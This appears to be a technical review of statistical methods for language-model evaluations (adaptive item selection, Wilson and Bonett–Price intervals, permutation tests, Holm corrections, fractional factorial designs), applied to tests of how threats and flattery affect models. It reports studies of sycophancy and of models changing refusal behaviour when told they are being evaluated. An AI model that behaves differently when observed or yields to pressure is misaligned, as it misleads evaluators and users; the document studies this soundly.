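| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
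|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

ATLAS estimates ability clearly better on two of the three benchmarks. It estimates accuracy about as well as 100 random questions do, while using 30% to 59% fewer questions. Looser stopping rules cut about two thirds of the questions with almost the same accuracy error.

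Both accuracy columns come from converting an estimated ability back into a percentage, and on WinoGrande this conversion seems to make the estimate less accurate. With 100 random questions, the converted estimate is off by 4.9 points, while the plain average of the right-or-wrong answers has an expected error of at most 4.0 points, whatever the model's true accuracy.

Adaptive selection can also give the neutral and threatened conditions different questions, because the test moves to easier ones if a threat lowers the model's estimated ability. The comparison then loses the benefit of pairing and depends on the calibrated difficulties remaining accurate under threat. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing questions adaptively in the neutral condition and repeating them with the threat, although questions chosen to measure ability may still measure susceptibility poorly.

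### When the new model is unlike the old ones

Calibration relies on past models, and a new model may fail on different questions. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that questions no calibration model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't rank a stronger model on them. They recommend updating the calibration regularly.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much this matters. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, usually revealing 50 answers from each new model. In one test, they split the models at random into old and new. In the other, the weakest half served as the old models and the strongest 30% as the new ones. The average errors, in percentage points, include these:

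| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined estimator, 50 items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average of 50 random items | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random items | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The regression learns from the old models how answers to the 50 questions relate to the full score. It works well for models similar to the old ones, but for stronger models its error is three times that of a plain average. The item response method from tinyBenchmarks degrades much less, with about the same error as the plain average. Zhang and colleagues also found that errors were larger for models whose answers were less like those of the old models.

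When old and new models are similar, the regression on 50 items has an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the mean of 100 random items. These results contradict the claim in their paper that random sampling with twice the data beats every other method even in this case. The claim does hold for stronger models.

The corrected average comes from a method called *augmented inverse propensity weighting*. It starts from the plain average and uses other models' answers to check whether the sampled questions were unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model gets 60% right on 50 questions sampled from 1,000. A regression based on the other models predicts 62% on those 50 and 58% on the other 950. The sample was probably too easy, so the method lowers the estimate by 0.95 × (62 − 58) = 3.8 points, from 60% to 56.2%. The method is safer than relying on the predictions alone, because if the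 predictions are worthless, the adjustment adds little except noise.

An evaluator can make the same correction in a manipulation test without any other models. Suppose the model answers all 1,000 questions under a neutral prompt and a random 200 of them again under a threat. The neutral answers serve as the predictions, and the estimated accuracy under threat is the neutral accuracy on all 1,000 questions plus the average paired change in accuracy on the 200. This estimate remains valid even if the threat affects some questions far more than others, which would violate the assumptions of the additive item response model.

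Li and colleagues also tested ATLAS on unfamiliar models. On ARC, a set of science questions, the accuracy error under the strictest stopping rule rose from 3.2 points to 4.4 when they tested on the Mixtral family after calibrating without it. It also rose to 4.4 for models released after the calibration set. These increases are moderate, but neither test set consisted only of stronger models, so the results don't rule out the failure that Zhang and colleagues found.

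Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, are more optimistic about learning from past models. They improved existing methods by switching to kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships, and improved them further by choosing questions that don't duplicate each other's information. The gains were consistent except when data from past models were very scarce. Manipulation tests will probably have very little such data, because leaderboards record answers to ordinary prompts.

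### How well random questions do

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared methods on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the questions. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.47 points for randomly chosen questions and 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks. Random choice also beat every method that learned from past models when the new models were stronger, weaker, newer or from other families. But the main tests used only five past models, far fewer than tinyBenchmarks was designed for. Methods that learn from past models improved when they had hundreds or thousands of them.

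The main weakness of choosing questions at random is that it occasionally produces a large error. Ling and colleagues show that this happens because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A set that is too easy for one model is therefore too easy for most, and evaluating more models on it doesn't average out the error. Their method, BestRand, draws many random sets and runs a few cheap models on a pool of questions. It then keeps the set on which those models' scores are closest to their average scores over the pool. This lowered the average error on the text benchmarks from 3.47 to 2.92 points.

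This remedy matters less in a manipulation test, because the difficulty of the questions largely cancels in a paired comparison. The remaining error comes from drawing questions on which the threat happens to work unusually well or badly. Choosing a set of questions by its neutral scores reduces this error only if those scores help predict on which questions the threat works.

Comparisons between models also show that estimating scores differs from estimating gaps. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked how far apart two models must score on a full benchmark for a small set of questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a method called Anchor Points estimated the models' scores less accurately than random sampling did, but it could reliably rank models whose scores were closer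 together. Its errors were evidently more similar across models, so they cancelled more when the models were compared.

Very small question sets couldn't detect small gaps between models. With ten MMLU questions, random sampling needed a gap of 20 points and tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5. With 500 questions, both needed 2 points. Random sampling became competitive with the other methods at about 250 questions on the larger benchmarks. Yauney and colleagues also looked at 32 models of the same size, since such models often have close scores. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, no method could reliably rank the 51% of pairs that were within 5 points of each other.

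These thresholds are only a rough guide for manipulation tests. One model's answers with and without a threat may be more alike than two different models' answers, which would make small gaps easier to detect. But ranking the two conditions correctly shows only that the threat does harm, and measuring how much takes more data.

### Hiding cells of a manipulation grid

None of these studies hid cells in a table of manipulations. Harmless templates are a poor substitute because their effects are small and probably don't conflict with each other the way some manipulations do. The 32-condition grid that An and colleagues collected would be a much better test. Anyone with the individual answers could run this test without new model calls, but the published coefficients aren't enough.

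One version of the test should hide random cells from all 32 conditions, and another should hide whole conditions, as the 16-condition half fraction and the eight-condition quarter fraction do. The second version is needed because a fractional factorial design relies on predicting combinations that nobody has run. PromptEval's results provide little evidence about such predictions, because it always reveals some answers from every template.

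For the same number of revealed cells, researchers could then compare several estimates:

- plain averages
- an item response model with a separate trait for each condition
- an item response model that adds up the factors' effects
- the same additive model with all two-factor interactions

Each method should be judged on how well it recovers the main effects, the interactions and the worst condition. For the worst condition, the most useful measure is the difference in accuracy between the condition the method picks and the true worst one. Average error over all conditions should be a secondary measure, since shrinkage can make it look good.

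Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max would be the hardest cases, because the system prompt reverses the effect of reality denial in both. Gemini's interaction coefficient is −0.5366, so a statistical model that only adds up main effects would misplace every condition by about 0.54 in log-odds from this interaction alone. For a condition in which Gemini gives in half the time, the error is about 13 percentage points. Giving each condition its own trait avoids this error but requires answers from every condition.

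Researchers should repeat the test within single subjects as well as on all 30,000 items. With that many items, even a small fraction of the grid contains enough answers for plain averages to do well, and most evaluators have far fewer items. Researchers should also repeat the test with many different draws of hidden cells, since Ling and colleagues' results show that a method with a good average can still fail badly on an unlucky draw.

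The grid has only one answer per cell and one wording per pressure, so a method could reproduce it perfectly and still be wrong about single items or other wordings. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* could help test predictions for other wordings, because most of its 13 pressure conditions come in three wordings. Researchers could hide one and try to predict its results from the other two.

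## Simulation studies of confidence intervals and significance tests

Checking the coverage of a confidence interval requires knowing the true value. Hiding cells of a complete dataset only partly solves this problem, because the model answers randomly and the dataset records only one draw of its answers. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true value, then generates artificial answers from it and calculates the interval thousands of times, counting how often the interval contains the true value. Setting the true effect to zero shows how often a significance test gives a false positive. Messing had to set the true average to show that coverage fell sharply as items were added.

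### Few items, and rates near 0% or 100%

In the simplest case, a confidence interval's coverage can be worked out by hand. Suppose a model gives in to a threat on 5% of items and the evaluator tests 30 items. There is a 21% chance that the model gives in on none of them. The usual 95% normal-approximation interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), then runs from 0% to 0%. Mainly because of this, the interval contains the true 5% only 78% of the time.

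The *Wilson interval* instead contains every candidate rate q for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(q(1−q)/n) of q. When the model never gives in, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 33.84 = 11%

A model that doesn't change its answer under any of the 30 threats might still change it about one time in nine. In this example, the Wilson interval has 94% coverage. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely is nearly the same, 0.1% to 11%.

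In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 items, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1. Even with 100 items, the normal-approximation interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. That average includes many true accuracies near 50%, where the formula works well, so the shortfall is larger for a model whose answers rarely change under manipulation. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed answers, were also too narrow. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage at every dataset size.

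Susceptibility needs an interval for a paired difference, and the same failure occurs there. If a threat changes none of 30 answers, the usual interval for the change in accuracy runs from 0 to 0. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods for samples of 15 to 100 items and recommends the *Bonett–Price interval* for paired right-or-wrong answers. It adds one imaginary item that changed in each direction. If b of n right answers turned wrong and c wrong answers turned right, then B = (b+1)/(n+2), C = (c+1)/(n+2), and the interval for the fall in accuracy is

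(B − C) ± 1.96 × √[ (B + C − (B − C)²) / (n + 2) ]

With no changes in 30 items, this method gives an interval from −8.7 to +8.7 points. In Arawjo's simulations, its worst-case coverage was better than that of the paired Bayesian method that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend. No bootstrap method reached 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, even with 100 items.

Confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors are also unreliable in small samples. In Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's simulation of questions grouped by passage, only a Bayesian model with a term for the passages gave intervals with the right coverage. The comparison favours that method, though, because the data were simulated from the model it assumes.

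### Two meanings of accuracy

A confidence interval can have the right coverage for one quantity and the wrong coverage for another. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two such quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is its accuracy on all the similar questions the test might have included.

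If a model always gets the same 100 of 200 questions right and the other 100 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. The usual formula gives a confidence interval of 43% to 57%, which is reasonable for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The same distinction applies to a manipulation test, where an evaluator may want to know how a threat changes the model's answers to these 200 questions or to questions of this kind in general.

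The study compares two ways of estimating generalized accuracy, taking plain averages and fitting a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), the kind of regression that Islam and colleagues used. Keller and colleagues applied both methods to simulated data and to 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the two methods gave similar estimates, but the GLMM's intervals were narrower. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

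The narrower intervals are reliable only if the statistical model is correct. Suppose, as in the earlier 32-condition example, that a factor's effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the GLMM let only item difficulty vary, its interval would contain the true average effect only about 75% of the time. Letting the effect vary between items as well corrects this but widens the interval.

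A mixed model can also show where repeated answers are worth collecting. The models in the study scored about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about logical validity. Results varied more from question to question on the table task, but more between repeated answers to the same question on the logic task. Repeats would therefore reduce the error more on the logic task.

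### Sharing information between small groups

Agent evaluations often have only about ten runs per task, too few for a useful interval on each task alone. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits a Bayesian mixed model in which the estimate for each task or topic also draws on data from the others. The resulting shrinkage stabilises estimates based on few runs, though it can also hide the worst condition in a grid.

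How far a task's estimate moves depends on the success rates of the other tasks. Suppose an agent passes one task in all ten runs. If the other tasks' success rates mostly lie near 0% or 100%, following a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, the estimate for this task is 95%. If they cluster around 50%, with both parameters equal to 5, the estimate is 75%. On GAIA, a test of AI assistants with 165 tasks, Luettgau and colleagues found that agents usually passed a task in every run or failed it in every run. They therefore use a beta distribution for the tasks' success rates instead of a simpler model with one rate for similar tasks.

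Luettgau and colleagues' first worked example has plenty of data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The Bayesian and conventional 95% intervals barely differ here. For coding, the Bayesian interval is 44% to 49% and the conventional one is 44% to 50%. For reasoning, both are 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the conventional approach is overconfident, but they plot the Bayesian 95% intervals beside bars of one standard error, which are by definition about half as wide as a 95% interval.

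The overall scores differ more. The plain average over all items is about 78% because there are five times as many reasoning items, while the Bayesian estimate is midway between the two topic scores. Weighting the topics equally is a choice about what to estimate and doesn't require a Bayesian model, since an evaluator can also do it by averaging the two topic scores.

Their rule for comparing two scores is risky in a manipulation test. Under it, scores differ when their intervals don't overlap, and are equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose a threat turns 25 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, lowering accuracy from 90% to 88%. The separate intervals overlap (88.1% to 91.9% and 86.0% to 90.0%), so the rule would not identify a difference, but the paired interval for the fall is 0.9 to 3.1 points, which is clear evidence of harm. The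 rule can also treat two conditions as equivalent because one was hardly tested. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 neutral items and 70% on ten threatened ones, the second interval runs from roughly 40% to 90% and contains the first.

### When a wording moves every item the same way

Standard significance tests can fail badly when the same wordings appear on every item. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied surveys in which a language model plays many *personas* (imaginary shoppers) and says whether each would buy a product. They wrote each message in many equivalent wordings, which they call perturbations. The personas correspond to items in a manipulation test.

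To create a case with no true difference, one study split 50 wordings of a message about buying sneakers into two halves and tested whether shopper personas preferred one half. In some designs, two standard tests with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% found a difference more than 80% of the time. The *sign test* counts how many personas favour each side and treats them as independent coin flips. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the size of each persona's preference. Both fail because a persuasive wording appeals to most personas at once, so their preferences aren't independent, and adding personas makes the problem worse.

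The tests fail when the two sides of the comparison have separate random shifts, as in the sneaker experiment, where each half had its own wordings, and in a manipulation test, where only one condition contains the threat. The equations in the paper don't quite describe this failure, because they give both messages the same shift for each perturbation, and a shared shift would cancel out of the difference.

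Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats wordings, rather than personas, as the independent units. For a threat, it would work like this:

1. For each wording, calculate the average change in accuracy over all items and repeats.
2. Average these changes over the wordings. Call the result T.
3. Give each wording's change a random plus or minus sign and recalculate the average. Do this many times.
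4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as T.

If the threat has no effect, a wording is as likely to raise accuracy as to lower it, so T should look like a typical result of step 3. This holds only if each wording of the threat has its own neutral prompt. If all the wordings share one neutral prompt, an unusual result for that prompt moves every difference in the same direction.

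The number of wordings limits how small the p-value can be. Five wordings have 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, and the observed pattern and its mirror image always count toward the p-value, so the exact p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. With six wordings the lowest possible p-value is 3.1%, but one wording that points the other way raises it to at least 6.25%. Eight or ten wordings is a more practical minimum.

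The following table gives the test's *power* with 50 personas, which is the share of experiments in which it detected a preference between sneakers and boots. The experiments in the last two columns cost the same.

| Model | 5 wordings, 5 repeats | 5 wordings, 20 repeats | 20 wordings, 5 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 10% | 11% | 35% |
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 49% | 100% |
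| Qwen3 14B | 66% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28% | 29% | 90% |

An exact test with five wordings would have zero power at the 5% level, so the first two columns can't be right. Drawing the signs at random can produce an estimated p-value below the smallest value the exact test can give, which may explain some of these detections. This minimum also contradicts the paper's claim that adding personas brings the power to 100% with any number of wordings. The evidence that repeats add little is still convincing, because repeats don't reduce the variation between wordings.

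In further simulations, Helm and Priebe compared eight ways of dividing a budget. The best in nearly every setting used ten times as many wordings as personas or repeats. This result depends on the assumption that the difference between the messages, in log-odds, is the same for every persona. If a threat's effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points and averages zero, the average over a sample of 20 items will typically be off by 4.5 points. Every wording shares that error, so a test with 200 wordings would often show a significant effect that doesn't exist for items in general. This is the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy again, with the roles of items and wordings reversed.

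### A fixed budget split between tasks and repeats

Confidence intervals for a fixed benchmark can avoid assumptions about how errors arise. The plan by Cheng and colleagues runs all 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them again, and its coverage guarantee comes from the random choice of runs.

The interval's width depends on how often the two runs of a task disagree. In a simpler version of the method, the interval extends 1.0 point on either side of the estimate if none of the 220 pairs disagree, and 2.7 points if 22 pairs disagree. Choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 planned runs completely at random would give an interval that extends about 2.6 points on either side for a model that passes half the time.

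Cheng and colleagues tested the full method by repeatedly sampling from recorded results for 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. With 1,100 outputs, the method's intervals were narrower on average than those from random sampling for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. To reach a total width of 4 points, the median configuration required 1,100 outputs, compared with 1,760 under random sampling.

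The advantage shrinks or disappears in other settings. With 15 repeated tasks instead of 220, the median reduction was 3%. The main method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons for agent tasks with up to two attempts per run, and in only 27 of 528 for runs of up to 1,000 responses. In constructed data where about 10% of the tasks had a second run and all runs of a task agreed, the intervals were 31% wider than those from random sampling when there were 128 tasks, but 34% narrower when there were 512. The method is therefore a poor choice for a small agent evaluation, where each run is expensive, unless it has been checked first.

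The method estimates one pass rate at a time, so it would also need adapting for a manipulation test. The evaluator could build a 97.5% interval for each condition and subtract them, but this would lose the benefit of pairing.

### Errors from the judge

More items can't remove a judge model's bias. High agreement with human raters, which evaluators often cite in a judge's defence, gave little protection against false alarms in Arawjo's simulations. For 1-to-5 ratings, several standard agreement measures were associated with the most false alarms when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them. A judge can agree well with human raters overall and still have a small bias towards one condition, and with a large sample even a small bias produces a significant result.

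*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the bias using human labels on a random subset. Suppose that, by the judge's labels, a threat raised deference by 12 points on 1,000 items. People also labelled 100 of these items in both conditions. On those 100, the rise is 14 points by the judge's labels and 9 by the human labels. The judge's labels overstate the rise by about 5 points, so the simplest corrected estimate is 12 − 5 = 7 points. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which is estimated from only 100 items.

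Arawjo's versions of nine common tests kept the false positive rate close to 5% under many kinds of simulated judge bias, as long as the labelled items were a random sample. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores is 0.4, the judge's extra scores help about as much as 50% more human labels would. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, Arawjo advises against using the judge.

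### Testing many factors and interactions

Five factors have five main effects and ten two-factor interactions. If none of the 15 effects exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. An and colleagues' regressions have 108 coefficients, not counting the intercepts, across six models and two outcomes. About five of them would be significant at that level even if no manipulation had any effect.

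The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 15 p-values must be below 0.33% to count as significant. *Holm's procedure* controls the same risk but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/15, the next with 5%/14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits only the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 5% × k/15, and counts the k smallest as significant.

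Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the other ten are above 0.05. Without a correction, five effects are significant at the 0.05 level. Only the first is significant with Bonferroni or Holm, and the first four are with Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits a short list of claims that each have to be right, such as the claim that a model passes a safety requirement. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing which interactions to examine in a second experiment.

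Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction to all 36 pairs in a published ranking of nine models by MMLU score. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after the correction, though each would have been if tested alone. Only total scores were available, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, under which some of these gaps would probably have been significant.

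To keep 80% power for one effect with a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests, an evaluator needs 82% more items than for a single test. The evaluator can use fewer items by naming a few effects of interest before running anything and treating the rest as exploratory. When all conditions use the same items, their results are correlated and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Arawjo found that the Romano–Wolf procedure, which estimates these correlations by resampling, worked well with at least 30 items.

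Any protection a hierarchical Bayesian model gives against false alarms comes from shrinkage, and depends on the effects roughly following the distribution the model assumes. Luettgau and colleagues state that such a model needs no correction because it estimates every parameter at once, but ordinary regression also estimates its coefficients together and still produces false alarms.

### Errors that real prompts may have

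Every simulation makes assumptions about how errors arise, and a method can look reliable because those assumptions suit it. Helm and Priebe, for instance, draw each wording's shift from a normal distribution, which makes extreme shifts very rare.

Real manipulations may have less regular effects than simulated ones. Suppose one wording in 50 lowers accuracy by 50 points and the others do nothing, so the average effect is a drop of 1 point. An evaluator who samples ten wordings has an 82% chance of drawing no harmful ones. With enough items, the confidence interval will then be so narrow around zero that it excludes the true average. Across repeated samples, coverage would be about 18%, whereas a simulation with normally distributed wording effects of the same average and standard deviation would give 95%.

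A simulation can fail in a similar way if it draws every wording independently. Texts by one writer tend to resemble each other, so the simulation would overstate the coverage of an interval based on one writer's texts.

The sneaker experiment suggests a check that uses real errors instead of assumed ones. An evaluator can write the neutral prompt in 20 ways, split these at random into two groups of ten, and run the planned test as if one group contained the manipulation. Repeating this with many splits of the same answers requires no new answers. If the test finds a difference in far more than 5% of the splits, its standard errors are too small. The evaluator still needs threats from several writers to measure how much results vary between wordings of a threat, because this check uses only neutral prompts.

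## Experiments run with a reduced design

A few teams have run only part of a grid from the start, as an evaluator on a limited budget would have to. Their experiments show that reduced designs are practical, and some gave useful results with a few thousand calls. But none compared part of a grid of manipulations with the complete grid, so they can't show how often a reduced design would mislead an evaluator about the effects of flattery or threats.

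### A half fraction, run twice

The clearest textbook case is about training a language model, not manipulating one. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reports how five on/off changes to a small model's architecture and training affected its *loss*, the error in predicting the next piece of text. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations, each with two random seeds. These 16 form the resolution V half fraction that excludes the baseline, where all five changes are off.

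Testing one change at a time would have been misleading about one of the five changes, an extra gate in the model's attention layers. When Sengupta added only the gate to the baseline, the loss fell by 0.019. On average across the 16 combinations, the gate raised the loss by 0.002, which is within the noise.

With one run per combination, the 16 results yield 16 estimates and leave none for measuring the noise. Sengupta first used a method that infers the noise from the spread of the estimated effects, assuming that most true effects are zero. Many were not zero, so the method overstated the noise about sixfold, and only three effects stood out from it. With the second set of runs, four main effects and six interactions stood out. A manipulation test usually avoids this problem because each item provides a separate estimate of every effect.

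The repeats could not separate aliased effects, as Sengupta points out. But the same 32 training runs could have covered the complete grid once. Each effect would still have been the difference between two averages of 16 runs, so the precision would have been the same, and nothing would have been aliased. The noise would have been harder to measure, though the higher-order interactions could have given a rough estimate. An evaluator with enough runs to repeat a half fraction should usually run the other half instead.

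### Prompts limited to three components

Xie and colleagues studied which of 15 instructions help a model solve school mathematics problems. The instructions included "Think through this step by step" and a request to verify the answer. Too many instructions can confuse a model, so the team allowed exactly three per prompt, which leaves 455 possible prompts. Each of their designs used 21 prompts, tested on the same 200 problems with Llama 3.1 8B. Each design therefore took 4,200 calls, compared with 91,000 for all 455 prompts.

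Standard fractions don't fit this limit because they turn each factor on in half of the conditions, so prompts would contain 7.5 of the 15 instructions on average. In one version of the smallest standard fraction for 15 factors, one of the 16 prompts has no instructions and the others have eight each.

The limit also means that adding one instruction requires removing another. The 21 prompts can therefore show which instructions work better than others, but not whether any of them beats a plain prompt. If every instruction raised accuracy by 5 points, all 21 prompts would score the same and every instruction would appear to do nothing. A manipulation test with this design would miss an effect shared by all the manipulations, so the evaluator should add a neutral condition.

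The ideal under this limit is a balanced incomplete block design, with every instruction and every pair of instructions appearing equally often. With 15 instructions in groups of three, exact balance on both counts takes 35 prompts. The 21 prompts have 63 places, so at best 12 instructions appear four times and three appear five times, while 42 of the 105 pairs never appear together. Xie and colleagues looked for *near-balance* with a computer search:

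1. Start with random prompts of three instructions each.
2. In each prompt, find the swap of an included instruction for an excluded one that most reduces a weighted sum of the two kinds of imbalance, and make it.
3. Stop when no swap helps, then try again from other random starts and keep the best result.

To set the weights, the team ran an 800-call pilot that tested the instructions one at a time. They then simulated which weights would best recover effects about as large as those in the pilot. This produced three tuned designs, one for each guess about how many instructions matter (three, four or five).

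In all three tuned designs, the same two instructions appeared harmful: setting up equations and organising the information in a table. The team then checked each design on new problems with two prompts, one combining its three top-ranked instructions and the other its three lowest-ranked. The lowest-ranked instructions reduced accuracy by 4 to 7 points for eight of the nine designs compared, including one with randomly chosen prompts. The exception was the tuned design whose regression had fitted the original results best.

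No design reliably found a helpful prompt. The largest gain was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, and the random design gained 1.1 points, the same as one of the tuned designs. Xie and colleagues attribute the random design's success to luck, because its regression clearly identified only one instruction. They may be right, but the tuned designs' significance tests are also doubtful. The paper reports ten residual degrees of freedom for these tests, but fitting 15 coefficients to 21 results leaves six.

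The advantage of a carefully chosen design can also be small when there is no limit on the number of active factors. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) reports a simulation with eight factors and 64 observations, in which the mean squared error was 0.14 with a standard fraction and 0.16 with randomly drawn combinations. Random combinations are therefore a reasonable fallback when no standard fraction fits.

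Xie and colleagues made about 42,000 calls in the main experiment, including those for one design they dropped from the comparison. With roughly twice as many calls, they could have run all 455 prompts and measured how far each design's result was from the complete one.

### Five of the eight versions of a warning

*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) studied whether models refuse more requests when told they are being tested. The study collected 32,170 answers in three phases. The last phase varied which of three claims a warning made: this is an evaluation, safety researchers will review the response, and someone will compare it with the model's behaviour in deployment. Jonnalagadda ran five of the eight possible combinations (no claims, each claim alone, and all three together) on six models.

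The full warning lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 6.7 points and raised Qwen3-235B's by 5.4 points. It had no clear effect on the other four models. None of the 18 tests of single claims remained significant after Holm's correction.

For both responsive models, the effects of the single claims added up to roughly the effect of the full warning (−7.7 points against −6.7 in one, and 5.1 against 5.4 in the other). Jonnalagadda calls this "additive-compatible" and does not treat it as proof that the effects are additive. This caution is right because the 95% interval for the gap in Opus runs from −4.7 to +7.1 points, which allows for interactions as large as the warning's whole effect. The gap also combines all four possible interactions, so a positive one could cancel a negative one.

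The study estimated each claim's effect by comparing one prompt containing a claim with the neutral prompt. The four prompts that contain a claim happen to form a half fraction of the eight combinations. A regression on all five conditions, assuming that the claims' effects add, would have reduced the standard errors by about a third without any further calls. Effects of two or three points per claim would probably still not have been significant after the correction. For the two responsive models, running the three missing pairs of claims on the same 297 prompts would have completed the grid with 1,782 more answers.

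The study's strongest result comes from its second phase, which used prompts that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had labelled as evaluation or deployment prompts. Refusal rates were 7.5 to 13.0 points higher on the evaluation prompts, and the difference remained significant after correction in five of the six models. But the label is a property of the prompt, so the experimenter can't change it while keeping the prompt the same. Evaluation prompts may contain more dangerous requests, which would raise refusals even if the models did not detect that they were being tested.

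In the first phase, Qwen3-235B seemed to refuse more often when its reasoning mentioned a test. The estimated difference, based on 63 prompts, was 22 points, with an interval from 1 to 43. Jonnalagadda did not find this effect in a preregistered replication on new prompts, where the estimate was −2 points. Collecting more answers to the original 63 prompts might have reproduced the false positive.

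### Twenty-six rewordings of seven prompts

A small 2026 project had the opposite balance, with many conditions and very few items. A team on an AI safety training course spent five days and about $80 on model calls testing whether rewording a prompt changes the results of alignment tests. They ran 14 models on tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. A language model wrote 26 variations of the prompts, with changes such as typos, a different tone or a hypothetical framing. The team ran each variation four times and each original prompt 20 times, but there were only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. If every prompt ran in every variation, the total was about 12,000 answers.

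The results were mostly inconsistent between models and tests, but this design would produce such inconsistency even if some rewordings had substantial average effects. On a test with two prompts, each model gave 248 answers. Suppose the model misbehaves about half the time, and a rewording's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The estimated effect of one rewording on one model then has a standard error of about 24 points. Unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error only to 14 points, because the test has just two prompts.

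With the same number of answers (248), the team could have used a fractional design to test 31 prompts under eight conditions, enough to estimate the effects of seven kinds of rewording. Each estimate would have had a standard error of about 7 points, because every answer contributes to all seven estimates. The team would have had to drop 19 of the 26 variations and accept some aliasing between main effects and interactions.

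A more consistent result was that hypothetical framing increased sycophancy. The increase was smaller in more capable models, though a few weak models accounted for much of that trend. Averaging over 14 models makes the result look better supported than it is, because all of them answered the same three prompts. If the framing happened to work unusually well on one of those prompts, that would affect every model's result.

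For almost all the models in the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed behaviour more than repeating the original prompt did. This suggests that wording mattered for these prompts, though the direction of the effect varied. The project applied the variations one at a time, so it could not show whether they strengthen each other, and the team suggested testing combinations next.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

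An evaluator who collects answers in batches can save money by stopping early, but ordinary p-values aren't valid for deciding when to stop. A test at the 5% level has a 5% risk of a false alarm if the evaluator checks the result once, at a time fixed in advance. If the evaluator checks after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 5%, each check is another chance of a false alarm. The risk is about 14% with five equally spaced checks and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% if the evaluator keeps collecting data indefinitely.

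*E-values* avoid this problem by treating the test as a bet against a hypothesis. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new result at odds that would be no better than fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every answer, reject the hypothesis once the total reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

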